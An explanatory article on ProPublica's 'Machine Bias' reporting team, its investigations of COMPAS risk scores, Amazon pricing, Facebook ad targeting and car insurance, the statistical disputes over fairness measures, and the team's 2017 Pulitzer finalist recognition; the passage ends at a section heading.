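# The ProPublica "Machine Bias" reporting team and its 2017 Pulitzer finalist recognition

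## Who made the "Machine Bias" series, and how did they divide the work?

"Machine Bias" is a series of investigative articles about computer programs that assess people, sort them into groups and set the prices they pay. ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom funded by donations, began publishing it in 2015. The series index, ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, lists 67 stories, some published years after the work described here. The best known is the article of 23 May 2016, also titled "Machine Bias", on software that scores criminal defendants. In April 2017 the Pulitzer Prizes named five of the series' journalists as finalists for Explanatory Reporting: Julia Angwin, Jeff Larson, Surya Mattu, Lauren Kirchner and Terry Parris Jr.

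A few terms recur throughout the series. An algorithm, strictly speaking, is a fixed procedure for turning an input into a result, but the team used the word for almost any automated rule or statistical formula that sorts people or goods. Larson acknowledged this loose usage in *Machine Bias with Jeff Larson*, a Data Stories podcast interview from autumn 2016, and said it bothered him "as a nerd". A risk score is a number, produced by such a formula, that is meant to estimate how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. A black box is a system whose inner workings outsiders cannot see.

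Companies seldom publish their formulas, so the team studied the results instead. In a summary of the series held by the association Investigative Reporters and Editors (IRE, 2016), the journalists described collecting and analyzing what these systems produce, using regression, other statistics and their own software. Roughly, the method is to gather many outputs and whatever can be learned about the inputs, hold constant the factors that ought to matter, such as a driver's record, and see whether the results still differ between groups. Such a test can establish that a difference exists, but it usually can't show which part of the formula causes it.

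The hard part was getting the algorithms' outputs. Angwin recalled in ProPublica's *How We Decided to Test Racial Bias in Algorithms* that she started with airline fares, which seemed to rise whenever a shopper checked again, but nothing publishable came of it. Larson counted fares and online shops among "a series of my failures." Reporters can demand records from a county agency, but airlines don't have to provide them. Larson said the risk-score article took a year and was still the easiest of these projects, because the county could provide the actual scores.

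### The five journalists

Angwin was a senior reporter at ProPublica and the most decorated of the five. According to the biographies in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Julia Angwin, Jeff Larson, Surya Mattu, Lauren Kirchner and Terry Parris Jr*, she worked from 2000 to 2013 at The Wall Street Journal, where she was on a team that won the 2003 Pulitzer for Explanatory Reporting and later led a privacy team that was a finalist in 2011. She had also written two books, one on MySpace and one on surveillance. Her degrees are in mathematics and business.

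Larson, the data editor, described himself on the podcast as being "on the nerdy side of journalists". He had won a Livingston Award for a 2011 series on redistricting. Mattu, a contributing researcher, had worked as an engineer at Bell Labs, held a fellowship at the research institute Data & Society and graduated from New York University's Interactive Telecommunications Program. Angwin later described him differently, as an artist first and a self-taught programmer.

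Kirchner, a senior reporting fellow, started at the Richmond Times-Dispatch, then covered digital security and press freedom for the Columbia Journalism Review and criminal justice for Pacific Standard. Parris was the engagement editor. Engagement reporters ask readers to supply data, documents or experiences as evidence. Before ProPublica hired him, Parris had run digital production and engagement at WDET, Detroit's public radio station.

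### Pairing reporters with programmers

In 2010, Angwin built an investigative team at the Journal that paired programmers with journalists. Over three years, it produced "What They Know", a series on the trade in personal data. According to Nieman Lab's *Former ProPublica journalists are launching a newsroom* (2018), she built a similar team at ProPublica after arriving in 2014. Larson worked on the programming for much of that team's work.

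Angwin was reacting against a practice she described in an interview with Schmidt (2018), *Watch out, algorithms*. In every newsroom she had worked in, a reporter would go to the data desk late in a story and order data "like it's a hamburger". By then the reporter already had a thesis built on anecdotes, and if the data contradicted it, a fight followed. More often there was no data, because nobody had an interest in collecting it. When a programmer is there from the first day, the pair settles on a question, then works out how to get data that could answer it, and only later learns whether there is a story.

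The roles overlapped in practice. For the risk-score article, Larson read about 2,000 cases by hand, and he thought Angwin and Kirchner had read many more. When Angwin found one of Larson's results implausible, she made him recalculate it four times and then ran the numbers herself.

No full list of credits for the series has been found, so any account of who did what must be partly inferred from bylines, job titles, award entries and interviews. Most of the bylines appear in *Julia Angwin*, Data & Society's listing of her work. Amy Webb reproduced the byline of the risk-score article in Nieman Reports, and a magazine reprint of Angwin and Parris's *Facebook Is Letting Advertisers Exclude Users by Race* gives another.

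| Story | Date | Byline |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal risk scores (the article "Machine Bias") | May 2016 | Angwin, Larson, Mattu, Kirchner |
| Amazon's product ranking | September 2016 | Angwin, Mattu (research: Kirchner, Larson) |
| What Facebook knows about its users | September 2016 | Angwin, Parris, Mattu |
| How machines learn bias | October 2016 | Angwin, Mattu, Parris, Seongtaek Lim |
| Facebook ads that exclude people by race | October 2016 | Angwin, Parris |
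| Car insurance premiums | April 2017 | Angwin, Larson, Kirchner, Mattu |

Only Angwin appears throughout the series. Larson and Kirchner appear on work that involved large sets of records, and Parris appears on stories that used or grew out of material readers had sent. Mattu did both kinds of work. He and Kirchner had already worked together on an analysis of Uber's surge prices, which Data & Society's *Lauren Kirchner* also lists.

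In the 2018 interview, Angwin recalled a smaller group: Larson, herself, "a halftime programmer, and a sometimes researcher". She did not name the last two. Mattu could fit either description, but Angwin may equally have been describing the team at the time she left that year, which included another programmer, Madeleine Varner. Lim also shared a byline, and Rob Weychert and David Sleight did design and production on the first Facebook piece. It is unclear who edited the series, since none of these credits lists an editor.

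### Amazon's product ranking

Many sellers may offer the same item on Amazon. The company's software picks one of them for the "buy box", the offer a shopper gets by clicking "add to cart", and puts the others on a comparison page. Amazon told American customers that it sorted this page by price plus shipping.

The team tested that with a program that posed as a shopper in Brooklyn without a Prime subscription. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed Amazon's Shopping Algorithm*, the program collected 6,973 vendor listings for 250 bestselling products over several weeks in the summer of 2016. When a listing gave no shipping price, the program put the item in the cart and went as far as checkout to find one. Every such listing belonged to Amazon or to a seller paying for "Fulfilled by Amazon", the company's warehousing and delivery service. The team then added shipping to every offer and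 reranked them. ProPublica described the program only as "our" software, but Mattu probably wrote it, as the only programmer on the byline.

ProPublica's *Amazon Says It Puts Customers First, But Its Pricing Algorithm Doesn't* reported that about three-quarters of the time, Amazon gave the buy box to itself or to a seller that paid it, even though substantially cheaper offers existed. Leaving out shipping also moved Amazon's and those sellers' offers up the comparison page in more than 80 percent of cases. Amazon's offer of a tube of super glue ranked fifth but would have ranked 39th with shipping included. Buying all 250 products from the buy box would have cost about $1,400 too much, or nearly 20 percent. ProPublica put the average overpayment at $7.88 per product, which would total almost $2,000 for 250 products, so the average presumably covers only products with a cheaper offer.

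Erik Fairleigh, an Amazon spokesman, answered that the buy box depends on factors besides price, including selection, delivery and service. He declined to say why the rankings left out shipping costs only for Amazon and its paying partners. In a later exchange, reprinted in Truthdig's *Amazon Defends Its Pricing Algorithm But Distorts Shipping Details*, the company said there was "no disparity" and that it had designed the sorting for orders to which shipping costs do not apply.

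ProPublica acknowledged that the ranking was correct for Prime members and for anyone spending $49 or more on eligible items. The finding therefore concerns non-members with small orders, the kind of customer the program imitated. For them the case is strong, and it doesn't rest on the price test alone. From 2013 to 2015, Amazon had advertised the missing shipping cost to sellers as "an edge when competing". Larson said the team had looked for an algorithm and found a business decision to bypass one.

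### Facebook's categories and the test advertisement

On 28 September 2016, ProPublica launched Breaking the Black Box, a group of explainers within the "Machine Bias" series, several of which included tools for readers. Nieman Lab described it as a four-part series. Later parts covered prices that vary by customer, headlines that news sites test on their readers, and artificial intelligence trained on prejudiced material.

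The first part came with a Chrome browser extension that showed readers the interests Facebook had assigned to them, a list Facebook kept deep in its settings. Readers could mark each category as wrong, creepy or "spot on" and could send the list to ProPublica, which promised in *What Facebook Knows About You* to collect no identifying details. Note to Self, a radio program from the New York station WNYC, also asked its listeners to take part. This is the clearest case of Parris's specialty shaping an investigation, because readers gathered the data.

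Readers sent in more than 52,000 distinct interest categories that Facebook had shown them, including "Breastfeeding in Public". The team compared these with the 29,000 categories that Facebook offered to advertisers. Nearly 600 of the advertisers' categories came from commercial data brokers, and most of those concerned money, such as household income or liquid assets. None of the brokers' categories appeared in the readers' list, according to the December 2016 story that Common Dreams republished. Steve Satterfield, a privacy manager at Facebook, replied that the company treated this data differently because the brokers sold it across many advertising platforms, and that members who objected could go to the brokers.

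ProPublica called the exercise a "very-unscientific audit", and volunteers who install a browser extension aren't a representative sample of Facebook's members. The lists can show that a category existed, which was enough for the next story, but not how common it was or how often Facebook got people wrong.

Some of the categories were "Ethnic Affinities", Facebook's term for groups it inferred from the pages and posts a member had liked. In its entry for a 2017 prize, *Breaking the Black Box* (Online News Association, 2017), the team said readers' submissions had led it to discover that advertisers could exclude people by race. To demonstrate this, the reporters bought an ad aimed at people looking for a home and set it to skip everyone whom Facebook had placed in its African-American, Asian-American or Hispanic groups. Facebook approved the ad within 15 minutes.

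The ad ProPublica bought ran in Facebook's housing categories but was not for housing itself, though people often describe it as a housing ad. ProPublica added this clarification to *Facebook Lets Advertisers Exclude Users by Race* on the day of publication, 28 October 2016. The purchase proved that the tool existed and that nobody at Facebook stopped this use of it, but not that any landlord had used it to turn people away. The civil rights lawyer John Relman still called the options "massively illegal" under the Fair Housing Act, which forbids housing notices that indicate a racial preference.

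Satterfield answered that Facebook's rules already banned discrimination, that an affinity was not a race, and that advertisers had legitimate reasons to exclude groups, such as comparing an English campaign with a Spanish one. Facebook would not explain the 15-minute approval. By 11 November, two weeks after the story, the company had changed course and said it would bar ethnic filters from ads for housing, jobs and credit, as *Facebook tweaks race-based ad targeting policy* (2016) reported. The team's prize entry said the change came six weeks after the story.

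### Car insurance in four states

The last of these investigations was the most statistically ambitious, and insurers fought it hardest. ProPublica worked on it with the nonprofit Consumer Reports for nearly a year and a half and published it in April 2017. Angwin was already thinking about the subject in September 2014, when she gave a talk at Data & Society on the future of redlining, the practice of denying services to minority neighborhoods or charging them more.

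Insurers had always said that drivers in minority neighborhoods pay more because accidents there cost more. To test this, ProPublica needed prices and payouts for the same places. Quadrant Information Services, a commercial supplier, provided 30 million price quotes. ProPublica sent public records requests for payout data to all 50 states and Washington, D.C., but only California, Illinois, Missouri and Texas could provide it by zip code.

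ProPublica's *How We Examined Racial Discrimination in Auto Insurance Prices* describes a method based on one imaginary customer, a 30-year-old female teacher with excellent credit and a clean record who drives a 2016 Toyota Camry. For each zip code, the team calculated the average loss, or what insurers paid out on liability claims divided by the number of cars they insured. It then fitted two flexible curves for each company, one for minority zip codes and one for the rest, to predict this woman's premium from the average loss. Finally, the team divided the average prediction for riskier minority areas by the average for other areas with similar risk. A ratio of 1.10 means the company charges 10 percent more in the minority areas for what looks like the same risk.

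In Illinois, 33 of 34 companies charged at least 10 percent more in minority neighborhoods than in white ones. In Texas 9 of 18 did so, and in California 8 of 21. In Missouri, the team found gaps that risk did not seem to justify at 21 of 25 companies. ProPublica's *Minority Neighborhoods Pay Higher Car Insurance Premiums Than White Areas* compares two Chicago neighborhoods. Insurers had paid out about $172 per car each year in mostly minority East Garfield Park and $216 in largely white Lake View, but Geico quoted the same safe driver $409 in East Garfield Park and $338 in Lake View.

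Some of the curves fit the prices poorly, and the team warned that its overall figures might be imprecise. It also took the poor fit as a sign that premiums had little to do with risk. For California, the team used the state's definition of "underserved" areas, which is based on low income and uninsured drivers as well as race, so the gap there may be partly due to poverty.

James Lynch, chief actuary of the Insurance Information Institute, a trade group, criticized the comparison in Insurance Journal's *I.I.I.: Why ProPublica Auto Insurance Report Is Inaccurate, Unfair and Irresponsible* (2017). The team had compared one driver's premium with the losses of every driver in a zip code. If people who drive a lot cost $200 a year to insure and people who drive little cost $100, wherever they live, then a heavy driver pays $200 in any neighborhood. But in a neighborhood of light drivers the average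 loss is only $100, so the heavy driver seems to pay double the local risk, and ProPublica's measure would show discrimination where there was none. Lynch wrote that he had explained this to Angwin by telephone and email in February, and that an actuarial firm his institute hired had agreed with him.

California's insurance department had a different objection, that one company's losses may not match the industry average. Nationwide had disclosed its own losses in a California filing, and when the team used those figures, the gap at its Allied subsidiary grew from 14 to 21 percent. This check doesn't meet Lynch's objection, because Nationwide's losses also come from a mixture of drivers. The team also repeated the analysis for all 44 of Quadrant's driver profiles and got similar results, but that doesn't meet the objection either, because it changes the premium and leaves the average loss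 the same. Lynch's neighborhoods were invented, though. For the objection to explain the findings, the imaginary teacher herself would have to cost more to insure in minority areas than in white areas with the same average loss. That could happen if her neighbors in the minority areas consistently drove less than people in the white areas, so that the same average loss reflected a higher risk per mile. Lynch offered no data showing that they did.

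ProPublica and Consumer Reports replied, in Insurance Journal's *ProPublica, Consumer Reports Hit Back, Cite 'Errors' in Industry Criticism* (2017), that they had given the institute all their data and code, and they invited insurers to release their own loss data in return. Larson defended the numbers in a radio interview that The St. Louis American republished. He said the team would happily run the analysis again if the companies published their private data. He also said the team had found a disparity between neighborhoods but had "never claimed that they were taking race into account".

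## How did the team test the criminal risk score, and has the result held up?

For criminal risk scores, the team could compare each defendant's computer-generated score with court records showing whether police had arrested that person again. In the insurance investigation, it could only compare an imaginary driver's premium with the average losses across a zip code.

The scores came from COMPAS, a product made by the company Northpointe. COMPAS turns 137 items, taken from criminal records or the defendant's own answers, into scores from 1 to 10. Race isn't one of the items, though some cover whether a parent ever went to jail and how many friends take drugs. "Machine Bias" reported that the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida, decided in 2008 to use the scores instead of building another jail, to help judges identify people they could safely release before trial. But Angwin recalled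 on ProPublica's podcast that the county's public defenders told her they had never heard of the scores.

### Getting and matching the records

The team chose Broward County because it is large, used COMPAS before trial and is in Florida, which has strong open-records laws, according to *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the methodology ProPublica published with the article. The county first asked for $11,000 for the records, but the price fell to $1,000 after ProPublica brought in a lawyer, Larson said on Data Stories.

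The sheriff's office sent scores for all 18,610 people it assessed in 2013 and 2014. The team discarded scores from parole, probation and other later stages, which left 11,757 people scored before trial. Angwin explained in a festival talk, covered in *What journalists can do to hold algorithms to account*, that the team began by making bar charts of the scores. Black defendants' scores were spread evenly from 1 to 10, while white defendants' scores bunched at the low end. That looked suspicious but proved nothing, since the two groups might have reoffended at different rates. The team spent the next six months finding out whether they had.

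The county couldn't supply criminal histories, so the team downloaded about 80,000 records from the county clerk's website. No booking number linked these records to the scores, so the team had to match them by name and date of birth, which Larson said "sort of sank my soul a little bit". Researchers at Florida State University had matched records the same way in a 2010 study of COMPAS in Broward.

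A typing error in a name or birth date could attach the wrong history to a person, so Larson, Angwin and Kirchner spent months reading many cases by hand. In a random sample of 400 cases, the team found an error rate of 3.75 percent, plus or minus 1.8 percentage points. That rate is small compared with the racial differences the team reported, though the methodology doesn't break the errors down by race.

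The team borrowed its statistical methods from medicine, where researchers routinely check how often a test misses a disease or wrongly finds one. An epidemiologist helped, and a few criminologists reviewed the study. The approach had already been used in criminal justice in 2006, when Kevin Whiteacre of the Salvation Army examined a different risk score among 532 men in a work-release program. That score wrongly classified 42.7 percent of the African American men as high risk, compared with 27.7 percent of the white men.

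The article's byline lists Angwin first, but the methodology lists Larson first, followed by Mattu, Kirchner and Angwin, which fits Larson's role as the statistician. Mattu's task is less clear. Only 20 percent of the people COMPAS flagged as likely to commit a violent crime went on to do so, a result Angwin had found implausible.

### Two kinds of error

The team defined recidivism as a new arrest within two years, because Northpointe wrote in its guide that the score was meant to predict a new offense in that period. The team left out traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date. COMPAS labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high, and the team treated medium and high scores as "higher risk" and counted them as predictions of recidivism.

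A false positive is a person rated higher-risk who doesn't reoffend, and a false negative is a person rated low-risk who does. The article opened with a false positive, a black 18-year-old who had picked up a child's bicycle, was rated high-risk and had no new charges two years later. Its example of a false negative was a white 41-year-old shoplifter with armed robberies on his record, who was rated low-risk and later broke into a warehouse.

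The methodology's tables cover 7,214 people of all races. These are the counts for black and white defendants:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, low rating | 990 | 1,139 |
| Did not reoffend, higher-risk rating | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended, low rating | 532 | 461 |
| Reoffended, higher-risk rating | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate | 805 / 1,795 = 44.85% | 349 / 1,488 = 23.45% |
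| False negative rate | 532 / 1,901 = 27.99% | 461 / 966 = 47.72% |
| Positive predictive value | 1,369 / 2,174 = 63% | 505 / 854 = 59% |

The article reported that 44.9 percent of black defendants who did not reoffend had been rated higher risk, compared with 23.5 percent of white defendants. These are the false positive rates. Among people who did reoffend, white defendants were much more likely to have been rated low risk. But the positive predictive value, the share of people rated higher risk who did reoffend, was about the same for both groups, and if anything slightly higher for black defendants.

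The article gave too little context for its finding on violent crime. Of 1,986 people with medium or high violence scores, 389 were arrested for a new violent crime, which is the 20 percent that Angwin doubted. But such arrests were rare overall, and about 8 percent of people with low scores had one. The score therefore did separate more dangerous people from less dangerous ones, although a judge who took a medium or high score as a prediction of violence would have been wrong four times in five.

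### Northpointe's objections and the July 2016 reply

Northpointe had disputed the analysis before publication and afterwards issued a 37-page critique. The company argued mainly that COMPAS predicted equally well for both races, and that the unequal errors were "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" on groups with different scores. It also considered the team's error rates useless to the agencies that buy the software, because an official who sees a high score doesn't yet know whether the person will reoffend and wants to know how likely that is.

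ProPublica published two replies, which its *July 2016 Archive* (2016) lists together. In the general one, which the online casebook H2O's *Risk Assessments* credits to Angwin and Larson, ProPublica conceded that black defendants as a group were more likely to be rearrested, but argued that this was "not the whole story". Among black defendants, COMPAS had put 59 percent in the higher-risk category, but only 51 percent reoffended. Among white defendants, it had put 35 percent in that category, but 39 percent reoffended. Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, told the reporters that such a system might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective and biased from the defendant's.

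Angwin and Larson also made a mistake in their reply, writing that "45 percent of black, higher risk defendants were misclassified", compared with 23 percent of white ones. Those percentages are the shares of people who did not reoffend who had been rated higher risk. Among people rated higher risk, 37 percent of black defendants and 41 percent of white defendants did not reoffend, so the misclassification rate was higher for white defendants.

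The team made similar slips elsewhere. ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*, from December 2016, said that white defendants with low ratings were far more likely to face new charges than black defendants with low ratings. In the team's tables, 29 percent of low-rated white defendants and 35 percent of low-rated black defendants faced new charges. The original calculations were sound, but the whole dispute is about which group to divide by, and the team sometimes described its percentages as shares of the wrong group.

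ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* addressed the narrower complaints. Northpointe had found overlapping time periods in one data file, and the team admitted the error, which affected four people out of 10,985. Northpointe also objected to grouping medium scores with high ones. The team answered that, according to Northpointe's manual, agencies should take more interest in both. It added that when it counted only high scores, black defendants who didn't reoffend were three times as likely as white ones to be rated high risk.

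That is true of the ratio, but the gap in percentage points shrinks because far fewer people of either race have high scores. Larson suggested on the podcast that courts should treat people differently only at scores of 9 or 10. That would produce many more false negatives.

### Why both sides could cite correct figures

Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, studied the team's data and published an explanation in October 2016. Write p for the share of a group that reoffends, FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV for the positive predictive value. Then:

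FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

This follows from counting. In a group of N people, Np reoffend, and a share 1 − FNR of those are rated higher-risk. For each of them, (1 − PPV)/PPV people with the same rating don't reoffend. Multiplying these three quantities gives the number of false positives. Dividing that by N(1 − p), the number of people who don't reoffend, gives the false positive rate.

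For black defendants in Broward, p was 51.4 percent, and the three factors, 1.059, 0.588 and 0.720, multiply to 0.448. For white defendants, p was 39.4 percent, and the factors, 0.649, 0.691 and 0.523, multiply to 0.235. The two products are the rates the team published.

If COMPAS had had the same positive predictive value and false negative rate for white defendants as for black defendants, the white false positive rate would have been 27 percent. That is still far below the black rate of 45 percent, only because a smaller share of white defendants reoffended. When reoffending rates differ between groups, no imperfect score can make all three measures equal across them.

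Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan had posted a related proof in September 2016. It applies to scores in general and needs no cutoff between low and higher risk. If a given score means the same chance of reoffending in both groups, then the groups must differ in the average score of people who reoffend, the average score of people who don't, or both, unless prediction is perfect or the groups reoffend equally often. Kleinberg told ProPublica that the three had downloaded the team's data hoping to fix the problem.

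Chouldechova reinterpreted the scores so that COMPAS was wrong equally often about black and white defendants. The share of higher-risk predictions that were correct stayed at 59 percent for white defendants but rose from 63 to 69 percent for black defendants. A higher-risk rating would then have meant something different for each group, which Northpointe had set out to avoid.

The usual view today is that both sides were right, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) repeats it. That's correct as arithmetic, but it doesn't settle which measure a court should care about. ProPublica called the software "biased against blacks" in its headline, which answered that question from the defendant's point of view without telling readers there was another.

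### The criminologists' rejoinder

Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp made the strongest case against the team's analysis in a September 2016 rejoinder, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. They argued that the team had ignored existing standards among psychologists and educators for detecting bias in a test. Under those standards, a test is fair if a given score predicts the same outcome for everyone.

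They reanalyzed the team's data on that basis. Among people with low ratings, 29 percent of white defendants and 35 percent of black defendants reoffended. The figures were 53 and 56 percent for medium ratings, and 73 and 75 percent for high ratings. In random pairs of one person who reoffended and one who didn't, the reoffender had the higher score 69 percent of the time among white defendants and 70 percent among black defendants. Considering race as well as the score did not significantly improve the prediction.

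These points don't overturn the team's finding. Using the team's cutoff on a slightly smaller sample, Flores and colleagues found false positive rates of 42 percent for black defendants and 22 percent for white defendants. When they counted only high scores, the false positive rates were 14 and 5 percent, and the false negative rates were 62 and 80 percent.

"False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses" also argued that the team had tested the scales on the wrong population, because Northpointe had developed them for people on probation or parole. The team had already told Northpointe that it used pretrial defendants because Broward mainly used the scores before trial. If the scales didn't suit those defendants, the problem was with the county's practice, which the rejoinder expressly declined to address. Angwin responded with an annotated copy of the paper, which a course casebook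 lists as *Pro Publica comments on "False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses"* (Angwin, 2019).

### "45 percent more likely"

The team also fitted a logistic regression, a formula that estimates the chance of a yes-or-no result from several factors at once. They used it to predict whether a defendant would get a higher-risk rating, based on race, age, sex, number of prior crimes, seriousness of the charge and whether the person later reoffended. With the factors other than race held constant, black defendants were "45 percent more likely" to get a higher-risk rating.

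The 45 percent figure applies to only one kind of defendant, though the article presented it as if it applied to everyone. The published coefficients give an 18 percent chance of a higher-risk rating for a white man between 25 and 45 who faces a felony charge, has no prior crimes and doesn't reoffend. For a black man with the same record, the chance is 26 percent, which makes him 45 percent more likely to get the rating. If both men have five prior crimes, the chances are 45 percent for the white man and 57 percent for the black man, a relative difference of only about 26 percent.

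The team never had the defendants' answers to the questionnaire, which limits what the regression can show. Larson said that with the answers, the team could have made a more robust claim about which questions caused the gap. Without them, the regression's estimate of the effect of race also includes the effects of other differences between the groups that it doesn't control for, such as employment or drug use.

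Controlling for later arrests doesn't solve this. A person with a 30 percent risk and a person with a 60 percent risk may both stay out of jail for two years, and an accurate score should still rate them differently. Flores and colleagues thought it logical that a group with more rearrests should have higher scores. The team answered similar criticism from Northpointe by saying that it wasn't trying to predict who would reoffend, only to see whether race and high scores were associated when other factors were equal. The regression shows that association but doesn't explain what caused it.

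Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, criticized how the team handled age. They inferred how COMPAS probably uses age from the lowest score at each age, which falls steeply among young people and then levels off. They subtracted this curve from each person's score and predicted the remainder with and without race. Including race barely reduced the error. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are known, and that the team was wrong to assume a linear effect of age.

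However, the team's printed table sorts people into three age bands (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45) rather than using a straight line. Bands that wide could still hide age differences between black and white defendants, so the worry is reasonable even if the description is inaccurate. Rudin and colleagues also lacked most of the questionnaire answers, and admitted that nobody outside Northpointe could verify their reconstruction. More damaging for the team, they found that a simple model using only age had error rates as "unfair" as those of COMPAS by ProPublica's measure.

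### The two-year cutoff

Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a mistake in the team's files by plotting the dates on which defendants had received their scores. Critics and supporters had used the files for three years without noticing it.

The court records ended on 1 April 2016, so only people scored by 1 April 2014 could have a full two years of follow-up. The team correctly dropped people scored after that date who hadn't reoffended, but it kept 998 who had. This raised the overall recidivism rate from the correct 36.2 percent to 45.1 percent.

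Removing those 998 people doesn't change the false positive rates, which depend only on people who did not reoffend. The false negative rates barely change, going from 28.0 to 27.9 percent for black defendants and from 47.7 to 48.8 percent for white defendants. But the positive predictive values fall from 63 to 55 percent for black defendants and from 59 to 49 percent for white defendants. The article said that 61 percent of people deemed likely to reoffend did so, but the correct figure was 52 percent. Barenstein noted that the violent-crime file has the same flaw, so the 20 percent figure is probably too high as well.

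The mistake made COMPAS look better at identifying reoffenders than it was, but left the racial disparity in errors intact. It also made Northpointe's defense look slightly stronger, since correcting it widens the gap between the two predictive values from about four points to six. Neither Northpointe nor Flores and colleagues had noticed the mistake.

### Reanalyses from 2025 and 2026

Researchers are still studying the Broward data. In *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms*, Han, Greenewald and Shah (2025) measured how long people went without a new arrest, not just whether they had one within two years. They compared black and white defendants within the same risk category and found no difference over short periods. Among people with low ratings, however, a statistically significant difference appeared after about nine months, and it remained when they compared people with the same score on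 the 1-to-10 scale.

The team's tables suggest the direction of that difference, since 35 percent of black defendants with low ratings reoffended, compared with 29 percent of white defendants with low ratings. This weakens the claim that a COMPAS rating means the same thing for everyone. It also does little to support the team's argument, because it implies that low ratings understated black defendants' chances of rearrest. Han and colleagues suspect the cause lies outside the software, perhaps in access to housing, jobs and social support.

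Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, come closer to the team's original conclusion. Using methods designed to separate causes from correlations, they concluded that race itself raises COMPAS scores and that models like COMPAS worsen the bias in their data. But the team assembled its files from Broward's records after COMPAS had scored the people in them, and the paper mistakenly describes those files as the data Northpointe used to build COMPAS. Its results may describe models fitted to the Broward data, but they can't show how much bias Northpointe's formula added to whatever data the company used.

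Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also point out that reliable data exist on whom police arrest but not on who commits crimes, which affects every calculation in this dispute. If Broward's police were quicker to arrest black people for the same conduct, the real difference in reoffending was smaller than the recorded 51 against 39 percent, and some of the people the team counted as correct predictions were arrested for things that white people did without being arrested. Northpointe's claim of equal accuracy would then be in doubt, and the team's error rates would need revising too.

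## What did the Pulitzer recognition cover?

The Pulitzer recognition that the five journalists received in April 2017 covered more than the COMPAS article. Entries had closed on 25 January, when ProPublica and Northpointe had been arguing publicly about COMPAS for more than six months.

The team was a finalist in Explanatory Reporting, which the Pulitzer Prizes define as reporting that "illuminates a significant and complex subject" with mastery of the subject, lucid writing and clear presentation. Investigative Reporting is a separate category, so although the team had carried out investigations, the jury's task was to judge how well it explained its subject.

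In a one-sentence citation on the team's *Finalist* page, The Pulitzer Prizes called the work "a rigorous examination" and praised the team for using clear prose and data analysis to make an abstract subject concrete. The organization named criminal justice, online shopping and social media as areas where algorithms shape people's lives.

### The stories in the entry

The 2017 prizes were for work published in 2016, according to The Pulitzer Prizes' *2017 Pulitzer contest opens for journalism entries* (2016). Criminal justice most obviously refers to the May article "Machine Bias", and perhaps also to the December story on why unequal error rates were mathematically unavoidable. Online shopping must refer to the September story on Amazon's product ranking. It may also include an explainer on prices that vary by customer, since the Online News Association listing mentions a tool for comparing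 the cost of SAT preparation courses by zip code. Social media refers to Facebook, the subject of stories in September, October and December.

These matches are inferences, because no list of the entered stories has turned up. The entry probably left out some of the team's 2016 work. The team published at least a dozen pieces that year, counting methodologies and replies to critics. The Pulitzer Prizes' *2026 Journalism Submission Guidelines, Requirements and FAQs* allow seven items in an explanatory entry, though the limit may have been different in 2017. ProPublica describes the whole series as the finalist, which is fair as shorthand. The car insurance investigation came out in April 2017, too late for the 2017 prizes.

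An entry could also name at most five journalists, and if more than five had contributed significantly, it had to be submitted as staff work, according to The Pulitzer Prizes' *Q&A format to replace entry letters in 2017 Pulitzer journalism contest* (2016). ProPublica named the maximum of five, which did not include Seongtaek Lim, who had shared a byline on the October explainer about how machines learn bias. The five names therefore indicate the main contributors but are not a full list of credits.

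### How the jury and the Board decide

The 2017 competition drew more than 2,500 entries for 21 prizes, and 102 jurors helped a 19-member Board choose the winners, according to China Daily's *Washington Post, NY Times win Pulitzer Prizes* (2017). The Pulitzer Prizes' *Administration of the Prizes* gives the fullest account of the procedure, but it describes the current rules, so some details may have differed in 2017.

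The Explanatory Reporting jury has seven members instead of the usual five because the category attracts so many entries. The jurors first agree on criteria, such as difficulty, novelty and impact, and then spend about two days examining all the entries, which can number in the hundreds. According to Poynter (2018), jurors eliminate entries in a series of majority votes until about a dozen remain, and then "the advocacy and arguing begin". They choose three finalists and three alternates, and write a short note for the Board on what makes each piece great journalism.

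The three nominations reach the Board unranked. Board members read them in advance, then meet for two days and choose a winner by majority vote. The other two nominees normally become the finalists. A three-fourths vote also allows the Board to give the prize to an entry the jury didn't nominate, or to move an entry to another category.

### Losing to the Panama Papers

ProPublica's team of five lost the 2017 prize for Explanatory Reporting to the Panama Papers, an investigation of offshore tax havens by more than 300 reporters on six continents. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), the newspaper company McClatchy and the Miami Herald had entered it in International Reporting, but the Pulitzer Board moved it to Explanatory Reporting. The reporters worked from a leak of 11.5 million documents and found offshore companies linked to more than 140 politicians, according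 to ICIJ's *Panama Papers wins Pulitzer Prize*.

The other two finalists were Joan Garrett McClane and Joy Lukachick Smith of the Chattanooga Times Free Press, who examined income inequality in their city, and the staff of National Geographic, who explored gender around the world. Magazines could enter every category for the first time that year.

These three finalists may have been the jury's original nominees, with the Board passing over all of them. The number of finalists is consistent with this. In the full list in Columbia Journalism Review's *The surprise 2017 Pulitzer winner* (2017), every journalism category has two finalists except Explanatory Reporting and International Reporting, which have three each.

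International Reporting had four recognized entries, although its jury should have nominated only three. The New York Times won, and the finalists were Chris Hamby of BuzzFeed News, The Wall Street Journal and the Panama Papers, which The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page still lists there despite its move out of the category. At least one of the four probably reached the Board some other way, perhaps as an alternate. Howard Saltz, a juror for the Public Service prize, told Poynter (2017) that his jury had forwarded at least one entry beyond its top three that year.

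ProPublica's team was probably one of the jury's three nominees, but the public record doesn't prove it, because the Board could have promoted an alternate in Explanatory Reporting as well. The jury's report would show whether it did, but the Pulitzer organization keeps deliberations confidential.

### ProPublica editors among the judges
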